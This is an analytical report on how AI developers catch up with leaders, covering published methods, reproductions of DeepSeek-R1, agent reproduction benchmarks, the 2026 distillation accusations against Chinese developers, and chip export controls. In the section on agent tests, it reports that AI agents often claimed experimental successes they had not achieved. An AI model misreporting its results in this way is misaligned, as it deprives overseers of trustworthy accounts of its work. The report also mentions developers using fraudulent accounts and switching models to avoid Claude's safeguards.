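A published method is a natural test of whether secrecy is what holds followers back, because every team gets the same document on the same day. The quality of the test depends on how much the developer releases.

### Five degrees of disclosure

A developer discloses the least when it releases only a result. Competitors then know that the goal is reachable, as other countries knew an atomic bomb was possible once the first had exploded, but they have to find the method themselves.

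A paper describes a method but usually omits some of the settings needed to use it. *DORA* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning system, states that its code is "currently confidential" but that the idea is clear enough for others to reproduce.

With a model's weights, others can use the model and study its architecture, but they can't see how the developer trained it. Training code contains many of the details that a paper leaves out. The fullest release also includes the data and the recipe for preparing and mixing it, so another team could in principle repeat the whole training run.

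Developers don't always release a model's technical report, weights and training data in that order. The Chinese company MiniMax published the weights of its M2.5 model without a detailed technical report (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*). Nvidia releases much of the data behind its Nemotron models, but not all of it (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

Most well-known open models are released without the full recipe for training them. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and none included the data recipe that the definition requires.

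### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1

Reasoning models are a good case to follow because the first one came with almost no explanation. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September. The model solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and showed that scores rose with more training and with more time spent on each problem. It did not publish the algorithm, the data or the model's size, and it hid the raw reasoning from users, partly for "competitive advantage".

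DeepSeek released R1's weights and a paper 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. *DeepSeek vs. ChatGPT* gives R1's AIME score as 79.8%. But DeepSeek had a head start because it had published R1's main training algorithm, GRPO, early in 2024. OpenAI's result may mainly have shown DeepSeek that this kind of training was worth a lot of compute.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the stages of the model's training. DeepSeek first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then applied reinforcement learning. It then selected good answers from the resulting model, trained on them and other material, and applied reinforcement learning again.

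In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and fixed rules score the answers, for example by checking the final number. Each answer then gets an advantage:

advantage = (its score − the group's average score) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

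### What the reproductions achieved

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) lists what DeepSeek withheld, including the training data and the settings for the main training stages. Other groups had to work these out or find a way around them.

One approach was to repeat the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had tried it on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba, which then scored 47% on AIME 2024. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University started from the same model, but its first run with GRPO scored only 30%. In *DAPO* (2025), published 56 days after R1, the team reported that after adding four techniques, it reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

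One of the four shows what kind of knowledge was missing. If the model gets a question right every time, or wrong every time, all the scores equal the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Such questions become more common as the model improves. The team dropped them and drew new ones until each batch was full of questions the model got right only some of the time.

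Like the short wire in the TEA laser, this was a small detail that someone first had to notice, and *DAPO* shared it with later teams in its released code. DeepSeek may have kept similar techniques secret or solved the problem differently, so the initial 17-point shortfall is as much evidence of withheld information as of missing knowhow.

The other approach was to train models on R1's answers. DeepSeek had trained smaller Qwen models on 800,000 examples, most of them R1's reasoning, and published the weights but not the examples. Other groups collected questions, had R1 answer them and usually kept only the answers that passed a check. All the models below have 32 billion weights.

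| Model | Training | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled model | 800,000 examples | 72.6% |
| AM | 1.4 million examples | 72.7% |
| Light-R1 | About 79,000 examples | 73.0% |
| LIMO | 817 examples | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model | No worked examples | 47% |
| DAPO | No worked examples | 50% |

Light-R1 matched DeepSeek's distilled model with about a tenth as many examples. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes a similar result for OpenThinker-32B, which used 114,000 examples. But these groups needed access to R1 itself, so their success doesn't show that DeepSeek's paper alone was enough.

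None of the models in this table reproduces the full R1, which has 671 billion weights. AM's larger version, with 72 billion weights, scored 76.5% on AIME 2024, about three points below R1. The test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about one problem.

The tests were also narrow, as most groups concentrated on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Only two of the projects that Zhang and colleagues reviewed explicitly reported removing test questions from their training data, and Light-R1's developers found parts of a common mathematics test in several other open datasets. Some of R1's behaviour remains hard to explain without its training data, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

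Eight weeks is still a very short time to reproduce and improve on a difficult training method, but ByteDance was already one of China's largest AI developers. The case shows how quickly a skilled team can follow an incomplete paper, not whether a beginner could do the same.

### What training logs pass on

A few projects try to release everything, so that outside developers can study them from the data onwards. Lambert's examples include OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Hugging Face's SmolLM, and Marin. None of these has a model in the top ten, but their records can document mistakes that a normal paper would omit.

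An early example is OPT, a model with 175 billion weights that Meta published in May 2022 with the logbook its engineers kept during training. When the loss started to climb out of control, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and lowered the learning rate, which determines how much each update changes the weights.

They also found a way to choose a safe checkpoint to restart from. They looked for a healthy loss scale, which is a multiplier that stops very small numbers from being rounded to zero, and for values in the model's last layer that shrank after the restart instead of growing without limit.

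The logbook and paper therefore gave others a remedy and a rule for applying it. But part of the rule no longer applies, because it uses the loss scale, which was needed for a number format that most developers of large models have since replaced. A newcomer would have to know enough about training to recognize which part is outdated. Four years later, the K2 Team could read all of this and still had an engineer decide how far to roll back.

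Ordinary papers omit much simpler details. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of them. Missing settings, such as the learning rate, made up 26.2% of the gaps.

Most authors could easily have written down a learning rate. Much of the unwritten detail that Liu and colleagues measured as tacit knowledge therefore reflects careless or selective reporting, which better documentation could fix.

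Researchers also tested better documentation by turning papers and code into structured packages for AI agents, with settings, evidence and, where available, records of failed attempts. Agents' accuracy in answering questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, but their success in reproducing it rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%. The smaller gain in reproduction fits the knowhow explanation, though it may also reflect details that nobody recorded, which a package can't restore.

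On five open-ended research tasks, records of failures helped agents make progress sooner, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying approaches very different from those in earlier runs.

### Tests with AI agents

AI agents are useful for studying how much can be reproduced from documents alone. Developers train them on far more technical text than a person could read, and in these tests the agents have no experienced colleague to ask.

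In 2025, AI agents did poorly at reproducing known training improvements, even with detailed descriptions of the code changes. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) took its tasks from a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. In each task, an agent started from one record and had to reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Agents built on leading reasoning models, including R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, fell short of the human speedups.

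Agents have since become much better at writing the code. PaperBench, a test from 2025, asks them to reproduce research papers without the original code. In its simpler version, which grades the code but not its results, OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% in 2025. In August 2026 Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reported 93.0% for its Qwen3.8-Max, 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.8% for Claude Fable 5. The graders were different models, so the size of the improvement is approximate. On the full test, which also grades the results, the best agent in 2025 scored 21.0%.

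Getting the right results still seems harder. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. For each paper, the agent had to run an experiment that reproduced one central result, chosen in advance, within a set tolerance. Another model graded the attempts from the logs and outputs, because agents often claimed successes they had not achieved.

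| What the papers' authors released | Share of conference papers checked | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 33% | 41% |
| Code and data | 44% | 27% |
| Data but no code | 13% | 15% |

The difference between 41% (14 of 34 papers) and 27% (9 of 33) could easily be chance. The lower rate for papers without code is more reliable, because all four agents did worst on them. Code therefore seems to help more than weights in small experiments, where training another model is cheap. Weights are worth much more for a frontier model, because few others could afford to train one.

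Failed attempts used only 29% of their compute allowance on average, so lack of compute wasn't the problem. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method tended to check a piece of it before using their compute. For seven papers, the released files gave a different setting from the one in the paper, so an agent had to notice the conflict.

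This looks like missing research judgement, but weak agents are an imperfect stand-in for inexperienced people. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and stronger models would probably do better. No one tried to reproduce the same papers by hand, so some of the failures may be due to flaws in the papers. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code. The papers and standards were different, but a rate that high suggests an experienced reader can often fill in what a paper leaves out.

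A much larger exercise in 2026 combined people and agents. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers from another leading conference in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, or 12%. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers. Many other cases remained undecided because materials were missing or tests were too small.

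All this evidence is from small experiments. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded anything that needed more than 96 hours on one H100 chip. Hugging Face's tests and debugging for SmolLM3, a small model, used more than 1,600 times that limit in GPU-hours. Agents may soon reproduce most conference papers, but that wouldn't show that documents are enough to run a large training job.

### Can publication create skilled teams?

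The R1 reproductions suggest that papers mostly help people who are already skilled. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team knew its score of 30% was too low because DeepSeek had published its own score. The team also knew enough to look for the cause. An inexperienced team with the same paper might have given up or blamed the base model.

But people can become skilled by repeatedly working through what others publish. Few of DeepSeek's staff had worked at a leading American developer when it caught up, so it must have learned a lot from public research. The American start-up Arcee may be a more recent case. Raschka had not heard of it before January 2026, when it released a model with 400 billion weights. According to Arcee's report, its base model performed almost identically to the base model of GLM-4.5, which the established Chinese developer Z.ai had released six months earlier. Arcee's design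 combined components like those in openly available models from Google, Ai2, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Published designs probably did a lot to help Arcee, a little-known company, get within about six months of an experienced one. However, Arcee's engineers may have been experienced themselves, and GLM-4.5 was no longer the best open model.

Lambert (2026) says in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the main advantage of China's developers is that they build on one another's published innovations. Z.ai, for example, adopted two of DeepSeek's techniques in GLM-5, and Moonshot had earlier borrowed DeepSeek's architecture. When teams publish every few months, a newcomer can compare its choices with those of several other teams and copy the ones that keep working. Learning this way is slower than working beside an expert but far better than relying on a single paper.

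Newcomers can learn this way only what others publish. Lambert also points to a general lack of frontier-quality recipes for the later stages of training. A team can therefore learn from public material much of what it needs to pre-train a good model, but less about the reinforcement learning that now separates the best models from the rest. It also needs enough compute to practise. Teams that both read and practise seem able to become skilled, at least to a level somewhat behind the frontier.

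### The leading companies publish less

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the number of training tokens and the share of the data that came from each source. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only a few general sentences on data and training, which state that OpenAI filtered "diverse datasets", trained the model on them and used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. The card describes safety tests at length, but a competitor could learn almost nothing from it about how to build the model. Google DeepMind's six-month delay for some papers is part of the same trend toward less openness.

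Researchers in general have not become this secretive. Of the NeurIPS papers whose materials Salunkhe and colleagues could check, 77% came with code. Several Chinese developers still publish detailed reports on strong models, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. Openness has declined mainly at the companies whose methods followers would most like to know.

Measurements of how far followers lag behind show no consistent trend, even though those companies' papers have become less informative. If followers had depended on the papers, the lag should have grown. Withholding papers may still have slowed followers down, since we don't know how quickly they would have caught up otherwise.

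Competitors can also learn by hiring staff or training on a leader's outputs. Lambert says it is accepted in Silicon Valley that engineers discuss their companies' technical secrets with friends after work. That would help nearby developers more than those in China, who rely more on one another's publications. If DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing, newcomers might lose more than they have from OpenAI's secrecy.

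## Training on a rival's model outputs

A developer that can't hire a leader's staff or read its papers can still put questions to its model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word once had a narrower meaning. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues published a method in 2015 in which the student learns to match the probability the teacher gives to each possible next token. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the student learns both figures. Companies that sell online access to a model don't show customers enough of these probabilities for this method, so a developer using another company's model as the teacher has to train the student on finished text.

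Distillation makes short lags harder to interpret, because it gives a follower some of a model's capabilities without the ability to build that model. Suppose a follower trains its model on a million of Claude's coding sessions. The model may become much better at coding, but the follower's engineers won't have learned how Anthropic chose its data or rescued a failing training run. Knowhow is hard to sell, but leading developers sell the outputs of the models they built with it, and followers can train on those outputs.

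Distilling well also takes skill. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, calls it "fundamentally a research problem", because data from a particular teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse for reasons that are hard to predict. A follower that distills a lot therefore gets practice in choosing and filtering data, but less in developing abilities that no teacher model has yet.

### The accusations of 2026

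Leading developers routinely distill their own models into small, cheap ones, which is uncontroversial. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described much larger campaigns and named seven Chinese developers.

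| Developer | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May–July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
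| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax secretly ran a service that resold access to American models.

The exchange totals are a better measure of how heavily developers used Claude than of how much training data they got, because an exchange does not necessarily yield a new training example. Anthropic found that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. It also found that Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

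Tom Uren's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (2026) describes an earlier count, which Anthropic sent to US lawmakers in June. Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. This period overlaps with the one in the September disclosure, so the two figures can't simply be added.

In October the think tank SCSP published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which reports a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. These figures come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they don't independently confirm the accusations. SCSP describes them as allegations by the provider and warns that a narrowing gap doesn't prove distillation is the cause.

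Other American developers made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs.

The US government went further in September, when the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and called distillation the "critical core" of their AI development. But the advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, which came out more than six months before either of them. They might have contributed to later versions, but they can't explain the releases that made DeepSeek famous.

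The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that Fable 5 came out too late and so probably had no effect on Kimi K3.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied publicly when TechInformed reported the February accusations. China's commerce ministry replied to the American announcements on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called them groundless, but its reply defended distillation more than it disputed any particular count. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and pointed out that American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

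The attributions come mainly from the companies whose models the followers used, and those companies have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for example, supports export controls on chips, and in February it argued that people were wrongly treating China's rapid progress as evidence that the controls had failed. But three American developers have reported distillation, and Anthropic says it matched some accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Several Chinese developers therefore probably distilled American models on a large scale. It is much less clear how much this improved their own models.

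### How much a student gains

The best public figures are for DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. DeepSeek also developed the teacher model, so it had no reason to hide the distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the distilled models by size on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
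|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The student with 7 billion weights came within five points of R1 on MATH but was 22 points behind on the science questions. A small student can apparently learn to work through a familiar kind of problem but can store less of the teacher's knowledge. Epoch AI points out a similar weakness in OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

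The savings in compute vary just as much. In Epoch AI's comparison, models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on GPQA Diamond and orders of magnitude less on MATH. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation can cut compute severalfold but probably not tenfold.

A threefold saving in compute is still equivalent to about 6 to 11 months of general progress, if the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3.5 to 10 each year. Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by three or four months on average, so without distillation the lag could plausibly be about a year. This is a high estimate, because a follower that could no longer train on a rival's outputs would find other sources of data.

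The amount of data doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens. Lambert estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns disclosed in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The researchers who built the open model Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens of worked examples.

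Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as too few to matter, but by his own conversion they would contain about 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, and Light-R1 needed only about 79,000 examples. A small, well-chosen set of examples can evidently greatly improve a model that is new to reasoning, but it would probably help DeepSeek less, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model. Anthropic's later count of 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks also makes the February figure of 150,000 a poor guide to DeepSeek's total use.

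A student model can outperform its teacher, although none of R1's students in the table did. Its developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, combine several teachers and then continue training by other means. Lambert gives the example of a version of Claude Sonnet that outperformed the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes this largely to Anthropic's distillation of Opus. A follower working through resellers would find this harder, because Anthropic had full access to Opus, including unreleased versions.

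The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. Lambert reports that open projects have had trouble replacing their older teachers with stronger ones, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. Blocking access to the best models might therefore hurt followers less than one would expect.

### What reinforcement learning has to add

Distillation mostly gives a model a starting point. In reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, and producing them takes most of the compute. A follower can't replace these attempts with a rival model's answers, so it still needs chips, a large supply of tasks and software that can run those tasks reliably.

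Training on a teacher's outputs first can help a great deal, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success, and nearly all the compute used on that problem will be wasted. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in ten, about 81% of groups will contain a success.

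*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers can manage without a rival's outputs. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, and a developer can also let its model try a problem many times, then train it on the successes. Both approaches take more compute. The researcher argues that the main difficulties come later, when developers have to build their own varied tasks, checkers that give reliable scores, and ways to stop the model from cheating.

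Anthropic's disclosures weaken that last point. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, Z.ai used it to write tasks and tests, and Alibaba used it to help develop environments for reinforcement learning. If so, the followers got help with some of the things closed developers keep private. Lambert doubts that grading by Claude made a substantial difference, because DeepSeek used few samples and the strongest models are too expensive for this work. Using Claude more generally as an engineering assistant could matter more, but that isn't really distillation, and any company with access to a good coding model gets the same kind of benefit.

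### How much of the catching up it explains

The argument that distillation helps followers a lot starts from how short their lags are. Anthropic says the followers' advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation helps China's AI developers remain "an even faster follower". If this is right, followers should fall further behind when they lose access to the models whose outputs they train on.

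The training costs that followers report would also be misleading. The NSA, CISA and FBI object to DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million figure because it leaves out the cost of the data.

But distillation can't account for the followers' own designs. Someone who reads a million of Claude's answers won't learn how to arrange a model's weights or keep thousands of chips busy. DeepSeek developed GRPO and a memory-saving design called multi-head latent attention, and Epoch AI cites both as signs of great research taste. They are strong evidence that DeepSeek has its own knowhow, but weaker evidence that the followers that borrowed its designs do. They also don't show that any follower could have matched Claude's work as an agent so quickly without learning from Claude.

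The argument that everyone trains on others' outputs also has some merit. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its Inkling model on data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American companies also buy worked solutions from human experts through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* calls this distilling from humans, and suggests that Chinese developers use models instead mainly because they are cheaper and less trouble. But distillation mostly helps developers who are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from.

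The White House took a middle position in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a memo that copied models can't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, the Washington Examiner reported. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, he wrote that they could appear comparable "on select benchmarks". His account fits the longer lags on private tests, but tuning to public benchmarks would produce the same pattern without any distillation.

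The two sides are partly talking about different stages of the work. The followers' designs and large training runs are good evidence that they can build strong models. For newer abilities, such as long coding tasks, training on a rival's outputs probably saved them months. Distillation therefore makes the knowhow explanation more plausible than the short lags alone would suggest, but it doesn't support the claim that followers lack knowhow altogether.

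### What the restrictions of 2026 should show

Restrictions on access could help settle the dispute. Anthropic strengthened its detection when it launched Fable 5, made Claude show only a summary of its reasoning, and added more protection in Fable 5.1. It also asks suspicious customers to prove their identity. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a US House committee advanced a bill in April that would authorise sanctions on those responsible.

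These measures may not work well enough to provide a test. Uren describes a large grey market in China, where resellers offer access to Claude at 70% to 90% below the official price and sell customers' conversations as training data. Professors, students and programmers help pay for this market, so it would survive even if AI developers stopped buying. Anthropic reports that when it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

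If the restrictions do work, the two sides should expect different results by about the end of 2027.

| Observation | If distillation explains most of the short lag | If it is mainly a convenient shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Lag on private tests | Grows to nine months or more and stays there | Grows a little, then shrinks again |
| Long coding and agent tasks | Followers lose the most ground here | No special weakness after a few months |
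| Abilities that leaders don't let outsiders use | Followers take much longer to match them | Followers match them about as fast as others |
| Developers that relied most on Claude | Fall behind those that did not | Recover by using other data |

The nine months in the first row are a three-month lag plus the low estimate of distillation's value, about six months. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts an outcome close to the right-hand column, a temporary setback that would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies, which have data from their own products.

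Cybersecurity may provide an early test of the third row. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to collect cybersecurity data from Fable because of Fable's safeguards, and switched to models with weaker safeguards. If followers still match Fable's cybersecurity ability within a few months, they probably don't need outputs from the best model.

ByteDance could provide a comparison for the last row. According to a commentary on the Chinese website Huxiu (2026), the company forbids distillation because it learned from TikTok how a commercial dispute can become a political one. ByteDance faces the same American chip controls as Moonshot and Alibaba, so if those two lose ground to ByteDance after losing access to Claude, the controls are a less likely explanation. ByteDance also has much more money than Moonshot, so how the gap between them changes matters more than how large it is. The comparison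 depends on ByteDance enforcing its ban, and one commentary is weak evidence that it does.

The leaders' renewed advantage in December 2026 came too early to be evidence for either side. Qi thinks tighter restrictions are pushing Chinese developers to rely more on their own models, data and methods, but says nobody can yet measure how much distillation had contributed. Followers can keep training on transcripts they collected in the summer and use one another's models as teachers. The first models that had to be trained without new data from Claude may not appear until well into 2027.

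## Export controls as a test of what holds followers back

In October 2022, long before Chinese developers had trouble using Claude, the United States began limiting the AI chips and chipmaking machines that companies can sell to China. These limits are close to the kind of outside event that Whitfill recommends studying, because they changed how much compute Chinese developers could buy for reasons unrelated to any team's skill.

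If compute is the main obstacle, Chinese developers should trail by about the amount expected from their lost compute. More chips alone should not let them catch up with the leaders if the main obstacle is knowhow.

### What the controls cover

A seller needs a licence from the US Commerce Department to supply the most powerful AI chips to China, or to a company anywhere with a Chinese parent. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so they apply to Taiwanese manufacturers. Since December 2025 the department has approved some sales of Nvidia's H200, an older design than the company's best chips. The US also put a 25% tariff on these chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

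The controls on chipmaking equipment have been in force since October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands soon adopted similar ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most important machines, which are used for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) explains that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 if the Dutch government had not blocked the sale under American pressure.

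Until recently, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with a "significant" amount of compute. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, so companies such as ByteDance can keep renting large clusters for that work, and their engineers can keep gaining experience on them.

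Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, and a renter at the threshold could repeat that run in about five months.

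The US no longer has a specific export category for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created one, but the government never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally removed the category.

American law also treats telling a foreign national about controlled technology, even inside the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This rule applies to chip technology in general, but the 2022 rules on AI chips exempted such disclosures, and published research is exempt too. No export-control category covers the general skill of training a language model, so an American developer can teach it to a Chinese employee, who can later take it home.

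| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and restricts Americans' work for advanced Chinese chip plants |
| October 2023 | The US adds chips that Nvidia had designed to fit the first limits, such as the H800 |
| December 2024 | The US adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with worldwide licensing of chips and controls on some model weights |
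| April 2025 | The Trump administration halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China |
| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume |
| December 2025 | It begins approving sales of the H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | It restricts remote access, requires licences for five more countries and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule |

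The five countries, which the Commerce Department thinks are likely to pass chips on, are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Another rule, which would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, remains suspended until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

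### How much compute China has

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide each chip's peak speed by that of an H100. By this measure, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The five largest American owners had 71%. Estimates of the world total range from 15 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's share would be between 750,000 and a million.

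*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites a similar figure backed by the Chinese government. Data from a Chinese industry conference put the country's capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents at the same numerical precision. But Tao also cites an older estimate that China had 15% of the world's compute, three times Epoch AI's newer estimate.

Smuggled and rented chips could change these totals a great deal. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has traced more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips to China. That is roughly one to two million H100-equivalents, depending on the chip models and whether the figure includes cooling. Customs records also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded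 only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Rented compute is even harder to count. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could have been renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure would nearly double what they own. The upper figure is almost half the world's supply, which is hard to believe, but nobody has published the records that would rule it out.

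| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | 750,000 to 1 million |
| Restricted Nvidia chips that reached China, by SemiAnalysis's count | About 1 to 2 million, possibly overlapping with the row above |
| Possibly rented abroad | 670,000 to 9 million |
| H200s known to have reached ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | About 20,000 |

The H200 approvals could have been an experiment in the opposite direction. Companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and the US approved 879,868 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If most of these had been H200s and had arrived, they would have roughly doubled the compute that Chinese companies owned. But the government's records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.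 Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

Chinese policy has been partly responsible for the shortage of Nvidia chips in China since 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that ByteDance and Tencent had US permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s each but had received only about 10,000 each by August. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers.

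### How far lost compute should set a follower back

Suppose that a given result needs less compute each year, by a factor of g. A developer with R times less compute than the leaders, but the same methods, should then trail them by

lag in years = log R ÷ log g

The estimates of g discussed earlier were mostly between 3.5 and 10.

| Compute disadvantage (R) | Lag if g is 3.5 | Lag if g is 10 |
|---|---|---|
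| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 15 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 22 months | 12 months |
| 14 times | 25 months | 14 months |

The last row is the ratio between the five American companies' 71% and China's 5%. The best Chinese developers have recently trailed the frontier by two to ten months, depending on the test, which is much less than one would expect from those ownership figures. A three-month lag would correspond to a compute disadvantage of only 1.4 to 1.8 times, and a ten-month lag to one of about 3 to 7 times.

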